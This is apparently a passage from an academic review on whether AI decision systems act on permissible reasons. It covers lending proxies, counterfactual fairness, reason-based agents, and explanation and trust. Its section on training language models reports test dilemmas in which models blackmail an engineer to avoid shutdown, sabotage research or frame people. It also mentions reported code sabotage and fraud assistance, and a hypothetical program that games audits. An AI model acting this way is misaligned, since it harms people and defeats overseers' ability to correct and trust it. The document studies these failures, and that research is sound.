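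Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, tried to turn tracking into design requirements for cars that can switch between human and automated driving. Baum and colleagues explain that, on this approach, a car may respond to every immediate reason to brake or merge but fail to track the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. They apply the distinction to an AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal makes sense because the slot is taken or the topic is minor, but over a week most of the refusals go to students, whom she is committed to supervising. A lender could miss the same kind of fault if it checked loan refusals one at a time.

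Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, says that a system responds appropriately if it identifies the relevant reasons, weighs them and acts on their balance. By this standard Model A is a poor lender, because it considers only debts. It may still satisfy the permissible-reasons condition, which doesn't require a decision-maker to consider everything relevant. Kozlovski's main point is that the relevant reasons do not always favour one option. When they don't, tracking reasons cannot require a particular answer, but a lender still must not use an excluded consideration to choose. Gardner's employer used one when he let sex decide between two equally good candidates.

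### Three requirements for a model

Applied to a learned model, these ideas suggest three requirements, though none of these philosophers states them in this form:

1. The model's outputs change when the relevant considerations change.
2. The outputs do not change when only excluded considerations change.
3. The model represents the relevant considerations themselves, and its outputs change because of them, not because of something that merely accompanies them.

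The outputs must also change in a sensible way. A lender who profits from late fees might build a model that favours heavily indebted people, and its scores would depend on debt as much as Model A's do. Another model might refuse people who owe 20,000 but approve otherwise identical people who owe 21,000. Its responses would be as hard to understand as those of the concertgoer who objects to $5 million but not to $6 million.

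The requirement about representation matters because nobody can test every possible case, even if a model that responded correctly in all of them would already meet it. An inspector might lower an applicant's debts by deleting some entries from her bank statement. If a language model then recommended approval, it might be responding to the smaller debts or to the shorter document.

A model can represent an applicant's debts without direct access to them. Model A uses a figure from her file, and the file can be wrong. But if she paid off her debts, a working record system would update the figure, while her postcode would stay the same.

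### The lender's models in numbers

Suppose the test data contain 1,000 applicants. The 600 with low debts all live in the north of the city, and the 400 with high debts all live in the south. Model A approves people with low debts, and Model B approves people with northern postcodes. Both models approve the same 600 people and refuse the other 400.

If an inspector changes only each applicant's postcode, none of Model A's decisions change, but all 1,000 of Model B's do. Changing only the debts has the opposite effect. The inspector does not need to know who repaid, because she is comparing each model's decisions with its own earlier ones.

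Now suppose that 120 of the 600 people with low debts live in the south the following year, and nothing else changes. Model A still approves them, but Model B refuses them, which means it refuses a fifth of the people with low debts. The two models still agree about 880 of the 1,000 applicants, so a lender who looked only at their rate of agreement might not be alarmed.

### A weight that may never decide anything

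A third model, Model C, uses both facts. It gives 0.7 points for low debts and 0.3 for living in the north, and the bank approves anyone whose score is above a threshold. In the test data, the 600 people with low debts score 1 and the others score 0, so Model C makes the same decisions as the other two models at any threshold between 0 and 1.

The model can give two other scores to people who are not in the test data: 0.7 to someone with low debts in the south, and 0.3 to someone with high debts in the north. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank approves the first and refuses the second, so postcode never changes a decision. With a threshold of 0.8, it refuses both, so an applicant with low debts gets a loan only if she lives in the north.

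| Model | Decisions that change if only postcode changes | Decisions that change if only debts change | Refusals among the 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| B | 1,000 | 0 | 120 |
| C, threshold 0.5 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| C, threshold 0.8 | 600 | 600 | 120 |

With the threshold at 0.8, postcode is clearly one reason for every approval, and it is why the bank refuses the 120. The 400 people with high debts in the south are a harder case. Changing only their postcode or only their debts would not get them a loan, so by the inspector's test, neither is a reason for refusing them. She has to change both facts to see that each was enough for a refusal. Gardner noticed the same difficulty with officers who act on two sufficient reasons at once.

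With the threshold at 0.5, the answer depends on what counts as the mechanism. If the mechanism includes the threshold, postcode affects scores but is not a reason for any decision. The bank is like an officer who dislikes an applicant's accent but refuses him solely because of his debts. If the mechanism is only the scoring formula, it does respond to postcode, and the threshold only keeps that response from showing in the decisions.

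For an applicant deciding whether to trust the bank, the second description is probably better. Banks change their thresholds when they want to take more or less risk. A cautious manager could make postcode decisive by raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, without changing the model or knowing that it used postcodes. The bank might also use the scores to set interest rates, in which case northerners would already be paying less.

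The case is also unusually simple because it treats debts as either high or low. Suppose that Model C instead multiplied 0.7 by a measure of debt from 0 for the heaviest debts to 1 for none. With a threshold of 0.5, a northerner would need a measure above about 0.29 and a southerner one above about 0.71, so postcode would decide the outcome for everyone in between.

### Shortcuts

The lender cannot tell from the test data which of these models it has, and may not be able to tell from the training data either. If debts and postcode match perfectly in past records, a model can fit those records equally well by relying on debts, postcode or both. Machine learning researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a feature that works in its training data but is not the one its developers intended.

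A well-known example is a program that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that it classified new pictures correctly but relied on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs and not in those of huskies. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. They also mention an alleged case in which a system meant to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones had learned to tell cloudy skies from clear ones.

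To expose the fault, the developers needed photographs that broke the usual pairing of animal and background, such as huskies in snow and wolves on grass. More photographs of the same kind would not have exposed it. Similarly, the lender needs records of people with low debts in the south and people with high debts in the north. If it has none, it can invent applications and run them through the model, but it still won't know whether people like these would repay.

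### Why deleting a column leaves its proxies

The worked example shows why deleting ethnicity from a lender's records need not remove its influence. If the lender deleted *debts* instead, the fitting procedure would use postcode, which contains exactly the same information about these applicants, and the answers would not change. Likewise, deleting ethnicity fails to remove its influence if ethnicity helped to predict past outcomes and other inputs still indicate it.

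In *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems*, Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues (2023) give an example from university admissions. In their diagram, race affects the decision directly, but it also affects applicants' qualifications, hobbies and addresses, which affect the decision too. Deleting race would remove only the direct effect, and deleting addresses as well would still leave the effect through hobbies. Several inputs that each weakly predict race may together predict it quite accurately.

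The lender cannot solve this by deleting everything that carries information about ethnicity. In the test data, debts match postcode perfectly, so if the postcode used by Model B indicates ethnicity, the debts used by Model A indicate it just as well. Debts are permissible because they affect whether a person can repay, whatever her ethnicity.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues proposed a test in 2017 that looks at causes instead of associations. On their definition, a prediction is counterfactually fair if a person would have received it with the same probability had her protected characteristic been different. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) restates the definition as a formula. With S for the protected characteristic, it reads:

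Pr(Ŷ(s) = o | Z = z, S = s) = Pr(Ŷ(s′) = o | Z = z, S = s)

Here s is the applicant's actual ethnicity, s′ is another ethnicity, and z is what the lender observes about her. Ŷ(s′) is the prediction she would have received if her ethnicity had been s′, and o is any outcome, such as a refusal. The equation must hold for every outcome and every pair of ethnicities. Both sides concern the same applicant, so the test does not compare her with someone else.

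The difficult part is deciding what else would have been different if a person's gender or ethnicity had been different. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) asks whether a 27-year-old man with a 60% chance of a loan would have had the same chance if he had been a woman. Changing only the gender entry would not answer this, because gender influences other entries. In the lender's case, both Model A and Model B would pass a test that changed only ethnicity, since neither uses ethnicity as an input.

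Suppose that ethnicity affects where people in the city live because of past housing discrimination. A southern applicant might have lived in the north if her ethnicity had been different, and Model B would then have approved her, so Model B fails the test. But if discrimination by employers has also left people of her ethnicity with more debt, Model A fails too, even though debts are a permissible reason. Counterfactual fairness is then stricter than the requirement to ignore excluded considerations. A lender who thinks it is acceptable for ethnicity to affect its decisions through debts, but not through postcodes, has to judge each causal path separately.

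Recent work has mostly tried to make the test usable. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) compares changing only the entry for the characteristic with having a language model also change whatever else it infers the characteristic has affected. The score is the distance between the tested model's two predicted probabilities, so zero means perfect fairness. The second method is only as good as the language model's assumptions about cause and effect, which could include stereotypes. The researchers also excluded cases in which this method failed to produce a valid alternative record.

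Observed data often do not determine how fair a system is in this sense, so Rho and Zhang (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, calculate upper and lower bounds instead of a single figure. They applied the method to COMPAS, the program that estimates the risk of reoffending, and found that changing a defendant's race to African-American was associated with a higher score. They classify this effect as spurious, meaning that it comes from factors associated with race and is not caused by race. They also found that being older directly lowered the score. An inspector who saw only the difference in scores could not have told the spurious effect from the direct one.

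Equal results for different groups are not a substitute for this test, because a characteristic can influence a model's outputs in ways that cancel out. A bank could mark down an ethnic group by postcode and favour it by some other input, leaving its approval rate the same as everyone else's. Some researchers have argued that a characteristic has no causal influence on a model's outputs if the outputs are statistically independent of it, but this assumes that influences never cancel out. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) reports that methods for equalising results between groups barely improved counterfactual fairness on two collections of face photographs, which suggests that the assumption fails there.

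Language models need a different version of the test because their answers are text. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* changes only the demographic information in a request and requires similar behaviour on the task. The wording may differ, since names and pronouns will. According to the paper, standard methods of training models with rewards do not enforce this, so it proposes training objectives that do. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) offers a framework for specifying such tests, including the purpose of the request, its context and how much difference to tolerate. It compares answers by similarity of meaning. For loans, an inspector should also compare the decisions themselves, because a letter approving a loan and a letter refusing one can otherwise be nearly identical.

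### Dependence is not yet a reason

Passing all three requirements does not show that a model acts for reasons in the full sense. A thermometer's reading depends on the temperature, but the thermometer doesn't treat the temperature as a reason for anything. Fischer and Ravizza also require a person to recognise a reason as a reason and do otherwise because of it. Tracking requires the pattern of responses but does not require the machine to recognise any reason.

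*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that systems built on optimisation can imitate responses to norms very closely but cannot be governed by norms. It compares them to a recording, which can be accurate or inaccurate but, unlike a witness, has no obligations to keep or break. On this view, a system is governed by a norm only if a control structure outside the optimisation can halt the process when a boundary is at risk. The argument may not apply to Model A, because the fitting procedure optimised its weights but the finished model just adds up numbers. Adding such a control structure also would not show that the model understood why the boundary was there.

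*Against Coercion* (2026) takes the opposite view, that current language models arguably already respond to reasons to some extent. It argues that they could not handle demanding conversations without tracking what their users want, and asks why a system that can respond to other people's reasons could not respond to its own. But responding to a user's reasons may only be tracking what the user wants, and a system must have reasons of its own before it can respond to them. The paper also treats weak responsiveness as sufficient, although Fischer and Ravizza found that standard too easy to satisfy and replaced it with moderate responsiveness.

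One sign that a person treats a fact as a reason is that she can tell when it stops being one. Baum and colleagues adopt as a working assumption Jonathan Dancy's view that a fact which counts for an action in one case may count against it in another. For example, a newly qualified surgeon may have large debts from her training but be very likely to repay them. A loan officer who cares about debts because they make repayment harder will give hers less weight. Model A will refuse her a loan because it treats debts the same way whatever else is in her file.

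An inspector could also test for this by adding the surgeon's job offer to the file and checking whether her debts then make less difference. A language model might pass this test where Model A fails. That would be good evidence that its recommendations depend on her ability to repay and not just on the size of her debts, but it would not prove that the model takes anything to be a reason. The permissible-reasons condition does not require that proof, because it requires only operative reasons in the modest sense. Someone who thinks applicants are entitled to a decision-maker who understands why their debts matter would need the proof, and changing inputs and comparing outputs cannot provide it.

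## Building systems that decide from stated reasons

An engineer could write reasons into a system and make it consult them before it acts, instead of inferring the system's reasons from its answers. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) designed such an agent in *Acting for the Right Reasons*. Dargasz (2025) built and tested a version of it in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*.

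### An agent with a store of reasons

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in an environment and receives numerical rewards that depend on what happens. Over many attempts, it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation, to collect as much reward as possible.

The environment is a simulated grid with two shores joined by a narrow bridge. The agent earns its reward by carrying a package from the northern shore to the southern one. People wander around, and some fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent walks into someone on the bridge, it can push them into the water.

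Baum and colleagues object to simply adding rewards for rescues and penalties for pushes, because this assumes moral importance can be put into numbers and the agent's choice would still rest only on the reward it expects. They instead give the agent a separate store of reasons, using a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty. Each entry is a default rule, which links a fact to a type of action and holds unless something defeats it. One rule might be "if someone is on the bridge, wait", and another "if someone is drowning, rescue them". The store, which starts out empty, also ranks some rules above others.

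At each step, the environment supplies the morally relevant facts, and a rule is triggered if its fact is among them. The agent then checks whether it can follow all the triggered rules at once, using a predefined list of the moves that could begin to fulfil each duty. If no single move fits all the duties, the agent records a conflict.

Next the agent looks for a set of rules it can consistently accept. A set qualifies if it contains exactly the triggered rules that neither contradict what the set requires nor lose to a higher-ranked triggered rule. If several sets qualify, the agent picks one at random. A filter called a shield then removes every move that does not fit the duties in the chosen set, and the agent takes whichever remaining move its reward training favours.

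A "moral judge", either a person or a program, then checks the move. If the agent has violated a duty, the judge names the duty and the fact that grounded it. The agent adds the corresponding rule if that rule is missing, and ranks it above every rule in the set it just acted on.

### One dilemma, step by step

Suppose the agent has learned both rules but no ranking. It stands just north of someone on the bridge, and another person is drowning on the far side.

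1. Both facts hold, so both rules are triggered.
2. To start the rescue, the agent must move down, onto the bridge. To wait, it may do anything except move down. No move fits both duties, so it records that it cannot fulfil both.
3. It tests the possible sets of rules. The set with both rules fails because each contradicts the other. The empty set fails because, if the agent has accepted neither rule, nothing stops either from applying. The set with only "wait" qualifies, and so does the set with only "rescue".
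4. It picks "wait" at random.
5. The shield removes the move down. The agent can still go left, right or up, stay where it is, or try to pull someone out of an adjacent square. It stays where it is.
6. The judge reports that the agent should have rescued the person in the water because that person was drowning.
7. The store already contains this rule, so the agent only adds a ranking, with "rescue" above "wait".

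The next time these facts conflict, the set with only "wait" no longer qualifies, because a higher-ranked rule defeats it. The agent goes to the rescue, at the risk of pushing the other person into the water.

One correction thus settles the ranking for every later case with the same facts. If another judge gave the agent the opposite correction, each rule would rank above the other. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to later work.

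### What the experiments found

Dargasz distinguishes goals, such as rescuing someone, from constraints, such as not pushing anyone. She trained one neural network to deliver packages, another to carry out rescues, and a third to estimate which moves would push a person off a bridge. When the agent has a duty to rescue, the rescue network takes control. When it has only a constraint to respect, the delivery network stays in control, and a shield blocks moves that the third network estimates would push someone off. The agent learned both rules and their ranking from 100 episodes of feedback from a judge, a program that ranked rescuing first.

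In 1,000 test episodes, the agent delivered every package and carried out a rescue in all 631 episodes in which someone ended up in the water. It also pushed people off the bridge 44 times. It detected the same number of conflicts, so it was doing what the judge's ranking allowed.

A rival agent, which learned from one combined reward for delivering, rescuing and not pushing, did better. It carried out a rescue in all 874 episodes that required one and pushed nobody. It had learned that people in this simulation drown slowly enough for it to wait until the bridge clears before rescuing them. It had also learned to go and wait where a person always fell in.

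Dargasz argues that the rival had learned quirks of the simulation that would mislead it elsewhere. She assumes the judge does not know how long people take to drown, and thinks ranking rescue first is sound given that ignorance. She then made drowning and pushing depend on chance and started every episode in the dilemma. With a 10% chance of drowning at each step, her agent arrived in time in 761 of 1,000 episodes and pushed someone in 456. With a 30% chance, it arrived in time in only 413 and pushed someone in 450. She accepts that the fixed ranking is harder to defend in the second case. She did not test the rival in this setup because the method for setting its rewards works only when outcomes do not depend on chance.

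Other tests changed the layout of the grid after training. The table gives results over 1,000 episodes, before any retraining.

| Change | Reason-based agent | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Place where people fall in moved from shore to bridge | 99 rescues in 396 episodes that needed one | 61 rescues in 791 episodes that needed one |
| Person who blocks one bridge moved to the other | 438 pushes | 195 pushes |

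When people began falling into the water at a different place, the reason-based agent kept heading for the old one. Its store contained a rule about people in the water, but its rescue network had apparently learned a location. This is the same fault as Model B's, even though the agent's stored reasons were sound. When Dargasz moved the person who blocked a bridge, the third network failed to recognise the danger at the new place. The agent pushed that person off the bridge in 438 episodes, without detecting any conflict of duties that might have excused it.

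Retraining the affected networks fixed both problems. This was easier than repairing the rival system, for which Dargasz had to recalculate the rewards and retrain the whole policy. The quirks of one layout had affected the skills the agent needed to act on its priorities, but not the priorities themselves, because those were stored separately.

Feedback about reasons may not correct such faults. The judge expected the agent to stay off the bridge while anyone was on it, but the agent had learned only not to push people, so it stepped onto occupied bridges. When the judge objected, the agent disregarded the objection because its store already contained the rule and ranking the judge was trying to teach.

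### Justified by the agent's own reasons

Baum and colleagues call an action internally justified if the reasons the agent has favour it overall, and externally justified if the reasons that actually exist do. The design is meant to guarantee internal justification. External justification also depends on whether the judge has taught the agent good reasons.

Neither internal justification nor the permissible-reasons condition implies the other. Suppose a bigoted manager acts as judge for a lending agent and teaches it the rule "if the applicant is foreign, refuse". The agent's refusals would be internally justified but would rest on an excluded reason. Now suppose the agent has learned that a secure job outranks heavy debts, but a fault makes it refuse a surgeon with a secure job because of her debts. Its reason is permissible, but the refusal is not internally justified, because the reasons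 the agent has favour approval.

Dargasz also claims that the agent is morally trustworthy. She adapts an account on which trustworthiness requires reliable competence and a consistent willingness that is normally grounded in a motive. Since artificial agents lack motives, she instead designs the agent so that it must follow whatever duties it derives. She adds that people can inspect the agent's reasoning, and her software displays the store as a diagram.

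The store makes one part of the agent much easier to examine than a credit model with millions of weights. An inspector could find the bigoted manager's rule by reading the store. But she would have found nothing wrong in the store of the agent that pushed someone off the bridge 438 times. The claim to competence therefore holds only in conditions like those in which the networks learned their tasks.

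Another gap is that the shield rules out actions but does not control why the agent chooses among the rest. Suppose a lender's store contains the rule "if debts are low, charge at most 8%". The shield would remove every higher rate, but the policy underneath might still charge southerners 8% and northerners 6%. Debts would affect every offer, as the positive form of the condition requires, yet postcode would determine who paid more. Since each rule links a fact to an action, the store has no obvious place for a reason of Raz's kind, which counts against acting on some other reason.

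### Finding reasons after the decision

An older proposal, *Reasonable Machines* (Benzmüller and Lomfeld, 2020), lets the opaque system decide first. A program called an "ethico-legal governor" then searches for a justification of each decision in rules that regulators have written in a formal language. A second neural network could also supply the reasons. Its workings would be hidden too, but Benzmüller and Lomfeld think this matters less if its reasons consistently meet legal and moral standards.

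They base the idea on a view of human psychology in which people mostly act on intuition and find reasons afterwards. They argue that society can often ignore someone's original motive if both her conduct and the reasons she gives meet its standards. Having to give reasons may also change her intuitions over time, and they suggest using the same feedback to retrain the opaque system. Their paper is a research manifesto and reports no experiments.

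A governor could help some of the lender's applicants. It would find nothing in the lending rules to justify Model B's refusals of the 120 southerners with low debts, and it could block those refusals. It would find a good justification for refusing the 400 southerners with high debts, but those debts played no part in the model's scores. Their refusals would still fail the permissible-reasons condition, unless retraining eventually made the model rely on the debts.

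When the rules allow either answer, as they often do for borderline applicants, the governor could justify either one, so the model's original grounds would determine the decision.

### Teaching language models why

Both designs need somebody to state the relevant facts and rules in a formal language. A bank's lending policy is written in ordinary prose and may explain its rules as well as state them, which could help with cases the rules don't mention. A loan officer told only to ignore postcodes might still count an applicant's dialling code against him, but if she knows that postcodes are excluded because they indicate ethnicity, she can see that dialling codes may indicate it too.

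Developers have begun to train language models on written principles, often collected in a document called a constitution. The training in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) has three stages. The model first learns from synthetic documents that describe the constitution's rules in various settings. It then learns from answers that another model wrote with access to the constitution. Finally, a third model checks the trained model's answers against the constitution, and the results serve as rewards.

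The clearest evidence on whether explanations help comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) aimed to stop a model from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it has a strong goal and an unethical way of pursuing it, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across three such tests, covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

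The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation in very similar dilemmas. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then used an extra instruction to generate new examples, and removed the instruction before training. The best instruction told the assistant to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The assistant resisted temptation in both sets of examples, but in the second set it was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons. Training on the second set reduced the rate to about 3%. The results were similar when they repeated some of the comparisons with sets of equal size.

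To test whether the lesson would carry over, Kutasov and colleagues also made training examples quite different from the tests, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of this material (a token is a short piece of text) worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the reasoned dilemmas. The resulting model also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Most of the benefit came from one step in preparing the advice, in which a model rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

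These results suggest that showing a model why an action is right can affect its conduct in new situations more than showing it the action alone. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the reasons, because the extra instruction also introduced values, such as honesty and deference to people, and the rewriting may have improved the advice in other ways. The main comparison was with examples of good conduct, not with rules stated without reasons. A cleaner test would train two models on the same principles and decisions but give only one the explanations.

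Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well, many of which describe the AI's reasons for acting. Training on both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of training on the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

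Other researchers have found that written principles can carry over to new cases. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, trained small add-ons for language models on synthetic texts consistent with a constitution. The add-ons made models better at resisting attempts to get round their safeguards, although the training texts contained no such attempts and no harmful requests. Bell, Zhang and Haque (2026), in *Reflect*, did no training. They had a model produce an answer and then reason explicitly about a set of principles. The model followed the principles better this way than when the prompt merely included a few examples. Neither result establishes that giving a model the reasons for a principle helps more than giving it the principle alone.

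OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early, negative results from training a model on documents that portray either aligned or misaligned AI. Misaligned documents made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. The kind of document made no substantial difference on more realistic tests. OpenAI and Anthropic used different documents, models and tests, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but OpenAI's results make it unsafe to assume that Anthropic's success would carry over to another developer's model.

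Success on the original dilemmas may not extend far either. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on their tests, but say this does not guarantee safety in other situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) has since described frontier models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. None of these experiments concerned loans, where the risk is that a model will use a convenient correlation, with no dramatic dilemma to show that ethics is at stake.

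### Whose reasons the system learns

In each of these methods, the system gets its reasons from someone else. The bridge agent gets them from its judge, the governor from regulators, and a language model from whoever writes its constitution and prepares its training texts. At Anthropic, earlier Claude models did much of that preparation, so their reading of the constitution influenced what the new models learned.

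Dargasz accepts that her claims about justification depend on the judge. She doubts that any one person or group should be free to impose its convictions on the agent, and she does not think that popularity makes a reason good. Her suggestions include choosing the judge by vote or public deliberation, giving ethicists a role, and starting the agent with reasons that many ethical theories support, though she presents these only as possible directions. For a lender, the law and the role of a loan officer already exclude some reasons, which would give a judge a starting point. Someone independent of the bank would still have to check what the judge taught the agent.

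### Conforming to a reason without deciding for it

A system can also learn to act as a reason requires without deciding for that reason. Training that rewards answers for fitting a constitution rewards every answer that fits, whatever produced it. In their main tests, Kutasov and colleagues likewise measured what the models did. The "reasoning" they describe in the training examples is the explanation the model gives the user, and they had switched off the longer private reasoning that some models do before answering.

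They did check whether models had merely memorised the constitution. Models that recalled it better also tended to answer open questions in line with it and to blackmail less, which suggests that the training taught them more than recitation. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. A lender's model might similarly learn to explain why ethnicity must not count, refuse loans to mostly the right people, and still give lower scores to applicants with foreign names.

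## Finding out for which reasons a system decided

### Whether trust requires an explanation

A bank can deserve trust before anyone has checked its model, but an applicant needs evidence to have good grounds for trusting the bank. Philosophers disagree about whether that evidence must include an explanation of how the model reaches its answers, and three of them debated this in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* in 2025.

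In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) argues that explanations are necessary only for kinds of trust that are inappropriate for AI. He discussed the argument in *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), an episode of the Australian radio programme Philosopher's Zone. Anyone can measure a diagnostic system's accuracy without opening it, by comparing its diagnoses with the diseases patients turn out to have. Baron also imagines finding an alien device that gives him recipes he likes. After using it for long enough, he could reasonably rely on it, even if it were impossible in principle to explain.

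Baron thinks that some moderate kinds of trust need no more than this. One is the unquestioning attitude that Nguyen describes, which a good record can support. Another is letting a system make a decision for you, much as a client gives a lawyer power of attorney. Someone who does this expects the system to work as its makers have said it will. In stronger kinds of trust, one person expects another to act from goodwill or a moral commitment. Someone who trusts a friend in this way to look after her cat needs to understand why the friend is doing it. She would also need to understand why an AI system acts if she trusted it in this way, but Baron thinks that such trust is a mistake because present systems have no minds capable of goodwill.

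Ning Fan replied to Baron in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025). According to Robertson's summary in *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Baron holds that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have a sound inductive basis for doing so, while Fan holds that opacity makes such systems unfit to be trusted. Robertson thinks Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. Von Eschenbach had earlier taken a position closer to Fan's, that transparency is necessary for trust.

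Baron's examples involve people who can check the results they get. The owner of the alien device eats every meal it recommends, and doctors eventually learn whether many of their patients had the disease. But a refused loan applicant never finds out whether she would have repaid, and nobody can tell Model A from Model B by the lender's record.

Even a moderate kind of trust can include an expectation about the reasons for a decision. If the bank has told applicants that its model assesses their finances, they expect it to do that, and Model B does not. To trust the model, applicants would then need to know which considerations it relies on. This is much less than knowing how millions of weights combine to produce a score, so Baron may be right that trust doesn't require a full explanation, though it may still require knowing these considerations.

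Baron also accepts that explanations have uses apart from trust. In his example, a government agency uses an AI system to calculate that someone owes a large welfare debt. If officials can say only that the system worked it out, the person has no way to challenge them.

### Accuracy and the final decision

In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) responds to writers who think that a sufficiently accurate system needs no explanation. Alex John London argues that medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work, and that choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain would harm patients whose diseases it missed. Maya Krishnan argues that developers can detect and correct discrimination by looking at the distribution of outcomes. On the lender's test data, this method would pass Model B whenever it passed Model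 A.

Buijsman's first answer accepts that outcomes are what matter. In high-stakes work, a person usually makes the final decision after seeing the system's output, so the system's accuracy does not determine how good the decision is. In one experiment he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those working alone were right 55.5% of the time, while those advised by a system with 86% accuracy were right only 53.9% of the time, because they kept their first answer in 72% of the cases where it differed from the system's. Recruiters in another study relied too much on the system. When 181 of them assessed 44 job candidates, those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

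It is uncertain whether explanations would solve this. The usual kinds list the inputs that mattered most or describe a change that would have altered the result. Studies have found that they improve decisions little or not at all. Buijsman points out that they also don't help people predict the system's outputs. He infers that the explanations failed to make the systems understandable, so we can learn little from these studies about the value of understanding them. There is limited evidence that explanations help. In a few studies, explanations designed for a particular task made people less likely to follow wrong advice. In another, people who saw only a chatbot's answers came to rely on it more than people who also saw explanations, and kept relying on it after it became less accurate.

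Buijsman's argument about challenging decisions applies more directly to the applicant. She needs to see the bank's data if it has the wrong figure for her debts, but if the figures are right and she thinks the bank drew the wrong conclusion from them, she needs to know how it reasoned. Some defenders of opaque systems propose publishing a system's purpose, error rates and biases instead. Buijsman thinks this would let people object to the system as a whole, but not to a mistake in a single case.

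Some arguments against opaque systems would apply even if outcomes were perfect. Kate Vredenburgh, for example, argues that people need explanations to pursue their goals within a system of rules and to hold others accountable for mistakes. Grant and colleagues instead count opacity against a system because of the duties of consideration that decision-makers owe. Babic and colleagues, like Muralidharan and Savulescu, however, think that a moral justification would serve people better than access to a system's workings.

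### Keeping the opaque system away from refusals

Buijsman thinks opaque systems can be used in high-stakes decisions if people can explain the final decision. People can often do this when the system's output is not itself a draft of that decision. In one of his examples, a program suggests which tests would reduce doctors' uncertainty about whether a patient has sepsis, and the doctors then make a diagnosis from test results they understand. In another, a health insurer's program automatically pays claims that score above a threshold. Employees examine the remaining claims without any AI assistance, so someone can always explain a rejection.

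A lender could copy the insurer by having a program approve everyone with a high enough score and having loan officers assess everyone else without seeing the scores. Suppose the program is Model B, in the year when 120 of the 600 people with low debts live in the south of the city. It approves all 480 northerners immediately and sends 520 southerners to the officers. If the officers wrongly refuse one in twenty of the people with low debts, six southerners and no northerners lose loans they should have had.

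Each of the six can ask an officer for her reasons and dispute them. But postcode determined who had to face an officer, and no officer's explanation would reveal this. The bank's routine checks on automatic approvals would not reveal it either, because all 480 approvals were correct. The arrangement makes the refusals explainable but does not ensure that the whole procedure uses permissible reasons, so a lender that adopted it would still have to find out what its program based its decisions on.

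### Explanations that give reasons

An explanation can be accurate but useless to the person who has to act on it, as a list of a large model's weights would be. Baum, Mantel and colleagues argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the best explanation for a person who makes decisions with a system's help is often one that gives reasons. They think someone usually has to be responsible for each such decision, and that she cannot be properly responsible without access to an explanation of the system's recommendation.

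They concentrate on cases where the person and the system disagree. Suppose a loan officer is inclined to approve an application and the program recommends refusing it. She may change her mind if she learns that the program gave weight to an unpaid court judgment she had overlooked, but she can overrule the program if she learns that it gave weight to the applicant's postcode. If she isn't told the program's reasons, she can only guess whether she or the program made the mistake.

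If the officer only wants the right answer about this applicant, any good consideration in favour of the recommendation may be enough. But to learn whether the program decides on permissible grounds, she needs to know its operative reason, which is harder to find out.

### Why after-the-fact explanations can mislead

One common way to explain an opaque model is to fit a simpler, readable formula to many of its answers. Babic and colleagues describe such methods as approximations made after the fact, and report the criticism that they merely rationalise what the model did.

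For example, suppose an auditor wants to explain the answers that the lender's Model B gave for the original 1,000 applicants. She has their debts and incomes but not their postcodes, which she considers an administrative detail. The formula "approve if debts are low" reproduces all of the model's answers, but it is a false explanation of them because the model doesn't use debts. The following year, the formula would mispredict the model's answers for the 120 people in the south with low debts.

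Giving the auditor the postcodes would not be enough, because a formula based on debts and one based on postcode would fit the original data equally well. She could test the program on invented applications in which debts and postcode don't match, but a dishonest lender could build a program that detects artificial-looking applications and scores them by debts, while scoring real applicants by postcode.

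An explanation can closely fit a model's answers without being faithful, meaning that it reports the considerations that produced them. Language models add a further difficulty because they write their own explanations, and nobody has to fit those explanations to the models' past answers.

### Hints that change the answer

Many recent language models are reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines the faithfulness of a chain of thought as the extent to which the written steps match the process the model actually used. That process is hard to observe, so researchers usually look for inconsistencies in the model's behavior.

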